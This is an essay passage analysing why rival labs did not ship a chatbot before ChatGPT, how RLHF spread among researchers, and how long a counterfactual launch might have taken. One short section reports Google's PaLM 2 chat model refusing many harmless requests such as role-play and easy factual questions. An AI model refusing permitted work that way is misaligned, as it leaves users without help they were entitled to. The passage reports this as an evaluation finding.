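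Pichai was also speaking in 2026, four years after the event, when RLHF had long been a standard part of building chatbots. By then it was easy to identify RLHF as what LaMDA had lacked, but that doesn't show that anyone at Google told him so in May 2022. In the December 2022 remarks that Windows Central quoted, Dean talked about problems with accuracy, bias and toxicity, and did not mention a missing training method.

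The remark is also more accurate about Google than about Alphabet, which Pichai also runs. Alphabet already had people who knew RLHF before ChatGPT appeared, because DeepMind had used it to train Sparrow, but they worked in a laboratory with its own priorities.

Pichai also suggested that OpenAI had been lucky to see how people used its models for programming, through its work with GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers share code. The improvement from one model to the next may have been more obvious in code than in ordinary language, and Google may have been missing that signal. This fits Dean's account of a company that looked at chatbots from the perspective of search. The admission is also against Pichai's interest, since it attributes part of the delay to poor judgement about the technology's value rather than to caution.

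### Sparrow and DeepMind's earlier chatbot

DeepMind presented Sparrow as research. The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims* noted that the laboratory's announcement described Sparrow's contribution to understanding how to train safer agents. No one at DeepMind is known to have campaigned for Sparrow's release the way De Freitas and Shazeer did for LaMDA's.

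In January 2023, TIME reported that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow (a test with invited users) that year. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said it was right to be cautious. The delay would give DeepMind time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, which Sparrow could already do but not reliably.

It is uncertain whether DeepMind made this plan before ChatGPT's launch. If it did, it was heading for a release on its own rather than reacting to ChatGPT. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls interviewing Hassabis in November 2022, a few weeks before the launch. But the article appeared after the launch and compares Sparrow with ChatGPT, so at least some of the information about Sparrow must have been added or updated after the interview.

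Hassabis's general attitude is clearer. In the same November interview he said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He had been similarly cautious about publishing. DeepMind's internal ethics committee had discussed whether it was wrong to publish the Chinchilla research, which explained how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. DeepMind published it partly because others already knew. Hassabis expressed these views before ChatGPT's success gave him a reason to justify DeepMind's caution, so they are better evidence of his motives than anything he could have said later.

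Hassabis's caution did not last. Five months after ChatGPT's launch, he said, "This is wartime", according to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

Thibault Sottiaux, who worked at DeepMind for six years and now leads engineering for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, gave a different explanation in August 2026. According to *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he wrote on X that DeepMind had built a product similar to ChatGPT, first called LMChat, a year before ChatGPT's release. He said the company kept it back because it might compete with Google Search, and that Google did not let DeepMind release products that could disrupt Google's existing business.

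In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, DeepMind was already prompting its Gopher model to act as a dialogue agent. LMChat could have been a chat window for a model of that kind, though this is only a guess. If so, it resembled ChatGPT in form but would have been much less reliable. No published test shows how good LMChat was, and Sottiaux didn't say in the reported remarks whether it used RLHF.

The rule Sottiaux described is plausible. DeepMind belonged to the same parent company as Google, and TIME noted that in 2021 Alphabet had ended years of talks about giving the laboratory an independent legal structure. In August 2026, The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reported fresh concerns that Google was absorbing DeepMind and taking away its autonomy. But Sottiaux works for Google's main competitor, and neither the rule nor LMChat is publicly documented. The proposed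 Sparrow beta is also hard to reconcile with a firm ban, unless the ban allowed a small private test or ChatGPT had made Google less strict. His statement is good evidence that DeepMind had an internal chatbot in 2021, but weaker evidence that fear for the search business prevented its release.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic, which had no search engine to protect, had about 50 employees when it finished training a chatbot named Claude in the summer of 2022. In Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, chief executive Dario Amodei says he decided against releasing it because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic continued internal safety tests instead, and ChatGPT came out about three months later.

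In a later podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. He said that waiting had probably gained the world "a few months" and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

Amodei's story makes Anthropic look good. The company markets itself as the careful developer, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Perrigo that it was betting that safer technology would make more money. Many people concerned about AI safety saw the decision to hold Claude back as proof that Anthropic meant what it said, so the story has commercial value even though the decision was expensive. Amodei was more measured, however, telling Perrigo that he suspected it was the right choice but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

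Anthropic also gave this reasoning nearer the time. When it began to release Claude in 2023, before anyone knew how large the market for chatbots would become, it said it was doing so because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller. Mallaby's account of a rumour at OpenAI, discussed below, also suggests that people outside Anthropic found a release by the company believable.

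Nobody can check how good Claude was that summer, because Anthropic did not publish an evaluation of that version. Staff were in awe of it, according to Perrigo, but developers are often impressed by their own models. Amodei has not said whether Claude still had the weaknesses of the assistant from April 2022, or whether they affected his decision. A company of 50 people might also have found it hard to serve a mass audience, although it had money to spend, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency firm FTX. Anthropic probably could have released something useful in September 2022, but it might have been a small service for developers rather than a free public website.

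Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other. If every laboratory had held back, all would have had more time to make their systems safe. But any one of them could gain customers and investors by releasing first, and a laboratory that expected its rivals to release soon had little to gain from waiting.

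In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. People had speculated about this since 2023, and one guess was that someone at OpenAI had heard about Claude or seen a demonstration. If Mallaby is right, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back achieved less than Amodei hoped, because Claude's existence alone put pressure on OpenAI.

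The rumour also makes ChatGPT's release date look partly accidental. OpenAI already had the model and the training method, but without the rumour it might have waited longer to release a chatbot. The evidence is one author's reconstruction of events inside a company that was not his main subject. People at OpenAI might also prefer to remember the launch as a response to a competitor, since this makes them less responsible for starting the race.

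### Character.AI, or LaMDA's creators without Google

De Freitas and Shazeer tried for more than a year to persuade Google to release a chatbot to the public, without success. They then started again outside the company, incorporating Character Technologies in November 2021 and opening its service, Character.AI, to the public about ten months later, in September 2022. This is close to a test of what happened once the obstacles at Google were gone. Shazeer said in an interview posted in January 2023 that they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He was promoting his company at the time, but the launch of Character.AI supports his claim.

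Character.AI let users create chatbots and talk to them. Some played well-known figures such as Socrates, and others played stock types such as a psychologist. LaMDA had done something similar well when it spoke as Pluto or Mount Everest. False statements were less of a problem in this kind of chat, because someone talking to an imitation of Socrates does not expect it to be as reliable as a reference book. The founders had found a use for the technology that avoided Google's worry about accuracy, but it differed from ChatGPT's, and people who wanted help with a spreadsheet had no obvious reason to use Character.AI.

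Character.AI, a public chatbot built by people who had left Google, opened more than two months before ChatGPT. Its launch shows that Google's reluctance had been a real obstacle and that a start-up could get round it. It also counts against Suleyman's description of LaMDA as ChatGPT before ChatGPT, because LaMDA's creators were free to act as they chose and still did not set off a comparable boom that autumn. Reliable user figures for Character.AI's first weeks are hard to find, so it may have been growing quickly on a small scale. Later figures are a poor guide to how it would have done without ChatGPT, whose launch drew attention to other chatbots as well.

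Its training is just as poorly documented. Fox Business says only that the start-up worked on technology similar to LaMDA, and Character does not seem to have published a paper on its first model. Character could have used LaMDA's combination of selected examples and reranking, or some form of reinforcement learning from its users' ratings. Without knowing which, one can't count its model as a public chatbot that succeeded without RLHF.

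Google later paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, after less than two years (Jucan, 2026, *Geniul în AI pentru care Google a plătit 2,7 miliarde de dolari*), so anything he now says about Google's missed chance will come from an OpenAI employee.

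## Would other laboratories have adopted RLHF without OpenAI?

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, as Shazeer and De Freitas did when they left Google knowing how to build LaMDA. Similarly, people who had developed RLHF at OpenAI later worked at DeepMind and Anthropic, the two laboratories whose assistants used it. If those laboratories used RLHF only because these researchers brought it from OpenAI, then DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant are poor evidence that anyone would have used the method without OpenAI.

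### An old idea becomes practical

Researchers were trying to train machines on human preferences before OpenAI existed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The earlier systems handled only simple problems and relied on hand-written features. The 2017 system used deep neural networks, which let it learn far more complicated behaviour.

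Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games or robot simulations and chose the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving a reward to every moment of a clip. It based each prediction on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, using the same formula that InstructGPT's reward model later applied to whole responses. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the simulated robot or game player to earn the predicted rewards. People kept comparing clips of its latest behavior, which stopped it from exploiting the network's mistakes.

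The method needed little human time. Each comparison typically took a person three to five seconds, and no experiment needed more than about five hours of comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand.

In his January 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Few people thought the idea worth pursuing, although it was available to everyone.

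OpenAI did not develop RLHF alone. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, one of its founders. The same three helped write *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed a research programme built on learned rewards. The table lists everyone who wrote the four early RLHF papers.

| Paper | Authors | Main step |
|---|---|---|
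| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) | Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg, Amodei | Learned games and robot movements from comparisons |
| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) | Ibarz, Leike, Pohlen, Irving, Legg, Amodei | Added human demonstrations |
| *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* (2019) | Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu, Brown, Radford, Amodei, Christiano, Irving | Moved to language models |
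| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Lowe, Voss, Radford, Amodei, Christiano | Made the method work well on summaries |

### Who took RLHF where

The move to language models was slow. According to Christiano, he and Alec Radford built a prototype at OpenAI in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around that time, started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure and finished its first project in 2019.

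That project had mixed results. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained models to continue a text in a particular style with very little human data. Their summarization models, however, were what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied text from the original. They also found that a model allowed to drift further from its starting point earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text. InstructGPT's training later included a penalty for such drift. The researchers released code, some of their human labels and fine-tuned versions of a smaller model, so any laboratory could build on their work from September 2019.

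Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. After the 2020 paper, the method seemed ready for use in products, and Ryan Lowe led the work that became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021. Leike, who had been one of the DeepMind authors in 2017, succeeded him, so expertise moved in both directions between OpenAI and DeepMind.

At DeepMind, Irving worked on GopherCite, a version of Gopher that answers questions and supports each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues presented it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper. They wrote that their approach followed the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, and noted that researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from human preferences for over a decade.

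GopherCite's training used about 33,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers completed six cycles of collecting ratings, training a reward model and applying reinforcement learning, so they must have started well before March 2022. They departed from OpenAI's approach for their first training examples, prompting Gopher to write answers and keeping the ones raters approved instead of paying people to write demonstrations. GopherCite answered single questions and could not hold a conversation, but it gave DeepMind a working RLHF system for language models.

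Many of the same people produced Sparrow six months later. Glaese and colleagues wrote that they had followed the 2020 summarization paper in repeatedly collecting new data with improved models. Irving was one of Sparrow's three supervisors and the only one of its 34 authors who had helped write any of the four early papers. DeepMind might have adopted RLHF without him, since the papers and code were public, but he had led the team that first made it work on language models.

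Anthropic had closer ties to the early research. Dario Amodei had co-written all four papers and Tom Brown two of them, and both co-wrote Anthropic's paper on its RLHF assistant. The assistant's method also came from the 2020 paper.

LaMDA, FLAN, T0 and BlenderBot 3 did not use RLHF, so their methods show no such debt.

### The separate debt to GPT-3

A laboratory could have adopted RLHF independently of OpenAI and still have been influenced by GPT-3, which showed how much a very large language model could do. The table lists these two kinds of influence separately.

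| System | Link to the early RLHF papers | Link to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | None in its method | Grew out of Meena, which came before GPT-3 |
| FLAN | None in its method | Used LaMDA's base model; GPT-3 served as a comparison |
| T0 | None in its method | Used T5, an older Google model; GPT-3 served as a comparison |
| BlenderBot 3 | None in its method | Used OPT-175B, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3 |
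| Sparrow | Followed the 2020 paper; Irving was a supervisor | Used DeepMind's own Chinchilla, but GPT-3 had encouraged DeepMind to invest in such models |
| Anthropic's assistant | Followed the 2020 paper; Amodei and Brown were authors | Eight of its authors had also written the GPT-3 paper |

Judging by who built it, Anthropic's assistant owed at least as much to GPT-3 as to RLHF. OpenAI's influence on DeepMind was less direct. The journalist Karen Hao reports in a book on OpenAI that Irving circulated a memo arguing for larger language models soon after joining DeepMind, and that the laboratory later put more resources into them because of GPT-3. Google has the best claim to independence because it had built Meena before GPT-3 appeared, although GPT-3 may have influenced LaMDA's size.

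The influence of OpenAI's RLHF research is also hard to separate from that of its large language models. In a later conversation with Anthropic's other founders, Amodei said that OpenAI scaled up its early language models because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of." If so, GPT-3 might have come later or been smaller without the RLHF research, and other laboratories would have had less reason to build their own large models.

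Amodei's account probably overstates the connection, since other people at OpenAI had their own reasons to want larger models. Christiano says that Radford's original work on pretraining language models had nothing to do with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. But he also thinks that people who blame safety researchers for speeding up AI have a better case against those researchers' work on training language models than against RLHF. On that view, GPT-3 helped OpenAI's rivals more than RLHF did.

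### The argument under Christiano's post

Christiano wrote his post two months after ChatGPT's release. Some people who were worried about AI risk thought RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that imitation learning, meaning supervised training on good examples, worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but thought that by then others would have had plenty of reason to develop it.

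His main critic in the comments, apparently the "Oliver" he mentions in a later footnote, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. The critic thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. In the year and a half between the two, no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. Anthropic had one, but the critic did not count it because many of the people behind it had worked at OpenAI.

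The critic also accused defenders of RLHF research of changing their argument. In conversations over the previous two years, the critic had warned that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. People had answered that it would not matter much commercially, and that the research was valuable because nobody else was likely to do it. The critic remembered Christiano arguing that if RLHF were so useful for products, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already be working on it, but admitted that this memory might be wrong.

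Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped. OpenAI had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he thought someone would have developed it once it did. For ChatGPT, he pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman's team would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good" even without the earlier research. If other developers had never adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

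The critic was unimpressed by the example of Schulman, because Schulman also cared about safety. The critic thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would mainly speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. The critic said that RLHF teams at other organisations would be better evidence, as long as they had no close connection to Christiano or his views.

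### How the claims hold up

ChatGPT had a better base model than GPT-3 and new conversational data, so the critic was wrong that RLHF was roughly the only difference between them. The comparisons of supervised and RLHF models suggest that Christiano's claim about imitation is more plausible for helpfulness than for preventing rare bad responses.

The claim that no other capabilities laboratory had an RLHF system was also wrong. DeepMind had published GopherCite ten months before the exchange and Sparrow four months before. But neither system meets the critic's stricter test, because Irving had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before helping to run both projects. DeepMind contributed to the 2017 paper, so it didn't merely borrow the method, but that doesn't make its later systems independent of that research.

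Nearly two and a half years passed between GPT-3's introduction and ChatGPT, not one and a half as the critic's mistaken date implied, so the critic understated the case. OpenAI's 2019 code had been public for more than three years when ChatGPT came out. Google and Meta both had strong researchers, large language models and paid raters, but their chatbot teams did not use RLHF. Pichai later said that LaMDA had no full RLHF version, which is consistent with this.

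Every laboratory known to have trained an assistant with RLHF by late 2022 employed at least one author of the early papers. This is the best evidence for the critic's view that RLHF was not about to appear everywhere. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the sample of laboratories is small and hardly any were trying to sell a general-purpose chatbot.

The example of Schulman is limited evidence about other laboratories, because he worked at OpenAI. He was certainly capable of applying reinforcement learning to chatbots. Christiano and colleagues had trained their simulated robots in 2017 with TRPO, an algorithm Schulman had helped to invent. He was not an author of any of the four early papers. If Christiano is right about him, OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without its earlier research on RLHF, but that would not show that Google or Meta could have done the same without OpenAI.

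It is also unclear what the people involved would have done without OpenAI. Christiano had published his first post on the topic in 2015, before he joined the company full-time, and Legg and Leike were already at DeepMind. Some of the others might have pursued the same research elsewhere, perhaps with less money and smaller models. RLHF seems to have depended more on a small group of people interested in AI safety than on OpenAI.

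### Why a company might have needed it anyway

A company with a popular chatbot would have had a financial reason to develop RLHF even if it had no interest in safety. Google's LaMDA already had human ratings, a model that predicted them and several candidate replies for each message. To turn this into RLHF, Google would mainly have had to train LaMDA on the predicted ratings of its own replies. Google would then not have had to pay for reranking every reply, a small expense in a demonstration but a large one for a service with millions of users.

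Menick and colleagues could get good results from GopherCite without reinforcement learning, but only by generating far more text. Raters judged whether its answers were plausible and supported by the quotation given with them. On a set of short factual questions, the supervised model met both criteria 50% of the time when it wrote one answer, and the RLHF model 61%. When the supervised model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the best, the figure rose to 80%. The RLHF model got 75% with the same number of answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

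These results support Christiano's expectation that cruder alternatives were the main competition to RLHF. A company might have used reranking until it became too expensive, then trained the model to produce the preferred answers directly. It might also have used a method like BlenderBot 3x's, which learned from good and bad replies without a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

InstructGPT made the advantages of RLHF easy to see. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on a website for MIT Media Lab alumni, predicted that RLHF would be "a big deal" and said that even researchers who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because a small InstructGPT had matched the far larger GPT-3. Once OpenAI had published that result, other companies had a strong reason to copy the method. Later RLHF models such as Meta's Llama 2 chat model therefore can't show whether those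 companies would have discovered its advantages on their own.

Commercial developers would probably have adopted RLHF or a close substitute once they had large audiences, so the evidence supports Christiano about the eventual outcome. It also supports the critic about the slow pace of adoption, because little suggests that any of these developers was about to adopt such a method in 2022 without the early papers or their authors.

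### Replaceable work and timing

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and had sped up dangerous AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He said that in most of science and engineering, the main effect of anyone's work is to make something happen sooner. If his work had also sped up AI, he considered that a downside to weigh against the benefits, and it did not make the work harmful overall.

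He had wanted RLHF early because he saw it as a first step. Researchers could study its failures only once they had built it, and more ambitious safety methods needed some of the same components. He also wanted developers to use a clean method whose reward they could change, rather than a collection of improvised fixes.

Developing RLHF earlier does not necessarily make chatbots arrive earlier by the same amount. Suppose a public chatbot needs both RLHF, which OpenAI has had since 2019, and a good enough base model, which becomes available in 2022. If another laboratory would otherwise have developed RLHF in 2021, OpenAI's early start gives safety researchers two extra years to study it but doesn't make the chatbot arrive sooner. If the other laboratory would have needed until 2024, the chatbot arrives two years earlier because of OpenAI.

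In effect, Christiano argues that the real history was close to the first case. He has a point, because OpenAI started years before anyone had a model good enough for a popular chatbot. But the same reasoning limits how much he can claim the work helped safety. By his own account, the research he had hoped to build on RLHF mostly didn't work with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

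OpenAI's experience also suggests that a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed a long time. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, and later judged his schedule too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The method was not ready for products until 2020. However, a later developer would have had better base models and probably more money, which should have made the work faster.

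In a footnote added long after the original post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did the most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He still thought people overestimated how much RLHF changed a model's behaviour compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used. If he is right, a laboratory could have released a chatbot before adopting RLHF.

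## How much later would a usable public chatbot have appeared?

The obvious measure of the delay is how soon OpenAI's rivals followed. Three companies launched chatbots within four months of ChatGPT. The table counts months from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

| Date | Event | Months after ChatGPT | Who could use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | 2.2 | Testers chosen by Google |
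| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing's chatbot | 2.3 | People in a limited preview |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude | 3.4 | Customers who asked for access |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard | 3.6 | People on a waitlist in the US and UK |

When Google announced Bard, it promised a public version "in the coming weeks" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). It announced that version six weeks later (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*). Microsoft (2023) offered its chatbot as a preview. Anthropic announced Claude after a few months of closed tests with companies such as Notion and DuckDuckGo (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). Quora, another partner in those tests, already offered Claude through its chat app, Poe.

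*How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reported that the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot similar to ChatGPT for March 2023. By 20 July, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, LMSYS (2023) was evaluating Claude 2 and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

By these dates alone, OpenAI had a lead of two to four months. But the dates reflect how fast rivals could respond to ChatGPT, and without it those companies might have behaved quite differently.

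### Why the gaps mislead

ChatGPT reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, Bove wrote, and Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, described the company as scrambling to catch up. According to *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, ChatGPT probably pushed others to deploy their models. Without that push, Google would probably have taken longer than 3.6 months.

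Anthropic's gap is even less informative. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* dates the first version of Claude to the spring of 2022, a little earlier than Perrigo's account does. The company said it released Claude because the gap between it and public systems had shrunk, which was largely a result of ChatGPT. If nobody had launched a strong chatbot, Anthropic's reason for waiting would still have applied in March 2023, and perhaps for a good while after. Its founders do not seem to regret waiting. As the company prepared to sell shares in November 2026, they told investors they were willing to make the same decision again, according to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026).

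Microsoft's chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model, as GeekWire's *Microsoft reveals new search engine and browser with AI copilot* reported, so it is not evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. It does show that Microsoft was working towards a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI had shown Microsoft the model in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft decided then to build it into Bing.

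All of this suggests that the gaps are too short. Companies also fear being overtaken even when nobody has overtaken them, which is a reason to think a launch would have come fairly soon anyway. OpenAI is the best example. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) argues that the boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, which carries the same story, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours about Anthropic's project led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to order a chatbot as quickly as possible. One of the sources recalled having two weeks to ship it.

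Roose reported the sudden mid-November order in February 2023, when memories were fresh, and Mallaby's history also describes a rumour about Anthropic. The two accounts are consistent, though they may share some sources. A rumour was enough to bring a launch forward by more than three months, and another could have done the same at a different company.

The wait also depends on how many companies might have launched a chatbot, because the first launch would have ended it. One company's reluctance is therefore a poor guide to how long the public would have waited. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of launching a good chatbot in any given month. Each would take ten months on average, but the chance that at least one launches in a given month is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so the average wait for the first launch is under four months. Real companies' decisions are not independent, since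 they worried about similar embarrassments, so having several companies would have shortened the wait by less than in this example.

### How did the rivals compare with GPT-3.5?

A launch date means little if the chatbot is much worse than ChatGPT. The first large public comparison came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors talk to two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, turned the votes into Elo ratings, the scale Anthropic had used for its own models. Their first ranking, on 3 May 2023, covered nine open models and none of OpenAI's. LMSYS added GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude a week later in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), and a chat version of PaLM 2, from the family of models behind Bard, in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023).

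The last column shows the share of contests each model would be expected to win against GPT-3.5, based on the Elo formula and the ratings of 25 May. A tie counts as half a win.

| Model | 10 May | 25 May | Expected share against GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1274 | 1225 | 62% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1224 | 1195 | 57% |
| Claude Instant (Anthropic) | – | 1153 | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1155 | 1143 | – |
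| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 1083 | 1054 | 37% |
| PaLM 2 chat (Google) | – | 1042 | 36% |
| FastChat-T5, 3 billion parameters | 902 | 941 | 24% |

Less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had a chatbot that visitors liked better than GPT-3.5 and a cheaper version that was about level with GPT-3.5. Google's model was clearly behind, so Bard's opening date is too early an estimate of when the public would have got something as good as ChatGPT.

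The rating of Google's PaLM 2 may be somewhat unfair. LMSYS roughly estimated that about a fifth of its losses came from refusing to answer. It declined many harmless requests, including role-play and some easy factual questions, and LMSYS noted that casual users mark down a refusal more than a subtle mistake. But the model also did badly in languages other than English and on simple reasoning.

A more basic limitation is that these ratings describe the models of May 2023, after every company had spent months watching what people did with ChatGPT. The Claude that won these votes differed from the Claude of summer 2022, and GPT-3.5 had changed as well. The ratings show that Anthropic could match OpenAI's public chatbot by May 2023, but not that it could have done so in November 2022.

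Open models took longer. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated Tulu 2, the best open model, at 1105 and a version of GPT-3.5 at 1112, nearly a tie. Vicuna, whose larger version was rated 1093, had been trained on ChatGPT conversations. Without ChatGPT to copy, open developers would presumably have needed more than a year.

### Pichai's nine months

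Pichai has twice estimated Google's own delay. At a conference in October 2025, he said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He added that the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have been content with Google releasing it.

In the April 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, he was more specific but harder to interpret. He imagined Google releasing LaMDA as a product elsewhere in "the multiverse", where he said the company "probably shipped that nine months later or something like that."

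He did not say what date the nine months should be counted from. He then mentioned Google's May 2022 conference, where the company had announced the restricted LaMDA demonstrations. Nine months after that is February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch and the month in which Google announced Bard. Counting from ChatGPT's launch gives the end of August 2023, and counting from the opening of AI Test Kitchen in August 2022 gives May 2023.

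| Starting point | Nine months later | Delay compared with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA demonstrations announced, May 2022 | February 2023 | Under 3 months |
| AI Test Kitchen opens, August 2022 | May 2023 | About 6 months |
| ChatGPT launches, 30 November 2022 | End of August 2023 | 9 months |

The last reading is probably the most natural, because the conversation was about why OpenAI had shipped first. "A few months" from the year before sounds like less than nine months. Pichai was also speaking off the cuff, and he has an obvious interest in a small number, since it makes Google's failure to ship first look like a matter of timing. In the same interview he compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which had surprised Google while it was working on its own video search. The comparison is odd because Google never caught up with YouTube by itself and had to buy it.

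Google had also been refusing to release a chatbot since 2020, so its chief executive's recollection of a plan is not enough to show that the company would have launched one in nine months. His figure is best treated as an optimistic estimate for Google alone.

### A range for each missing factor

The evidence supports rough ranges at best. The ranges below are the author's inference. Nobody has measured or forecast the delay, and each range has perhaps a two in three chance of containing the true figure.

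| What is missing | Delay (author's inference) | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 | 2 to 6 months | OpenAI remains free to launch a chatbot later |
| OpenAI's use of RLHF | 0 to 9 months | How many bad responses OpenAI would have tolerated |
| All of OpenAI's RLHF research since 2017 | 6 months to 2 years | Whether any large developer would have launched a chatbot without RLHF |

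**No launch in November.** This case is the easiest to estimate because OpenAI had an alternative date. GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, so a chatbot released with it would have arrived three and a half months after ChatGPT did. Microsoft's chatbot might have come first. Microsoft had been testing a version on users in India since late 2021, according to ZDNet's *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. Its bad behaviour makes it a doubtful candidate for a usable chatbot, but it would have shown the public what such a model could do. The upper end of the range allows for delays, which are common in software.

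If OpenAI and Microsoft had both stayed out for good, the answer would change a lot, and a delay of roughly 4 to 12 months seems more likely. The public would then have depended on Google, which was slow, on Anthropic, which was waiting for someone else to release a chatbot first, or on a start-up using OpenAI's API. Start-ups had access to text-davinci-003, which was a good model, but they had been able to build on its predecessor for months and none had come close to ChatGPT's success.

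Without RLHF, OpenAI would still have had GPT-3.5 and its trainers' conversations. It might have released a supervised chatbot on the same day as ChatGPT, in response to the same rumour. Schulman thought repeated rounds of correction could bring such a chatbot close to ChatGPT, but they would have taken longer. Anthropic's weekly updates of its assistant ran for about five weeks, so a few months is a reasonable guess for that delay.

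Christiano and his critic disagreed about this case in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano thought ChatGPT's effect "would have been very similar" with supervised training on good dialogues. The critic thought such data would have been much harder to produce, and that the resulting chatbot would have been harder to keep from saying controversial things, which the critic considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that the biggest problem with those chatbots was that their models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

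Both were partly right. BlenderBot 3 was not very good even at ordinary tasks, and a better base model would have made a supervised chatbot useful to many people. But whether OpenAI would have released one depends on how much embarrassment it would tolerate. OpenAI had less to lose than Google and launched ChatGPT with known faults, so the lower half of the range is more likely. The upper half covers the possibility that OpenAI would have found the chatbot too unreliable, and that everyone would have waited for a better model or for a competitor.

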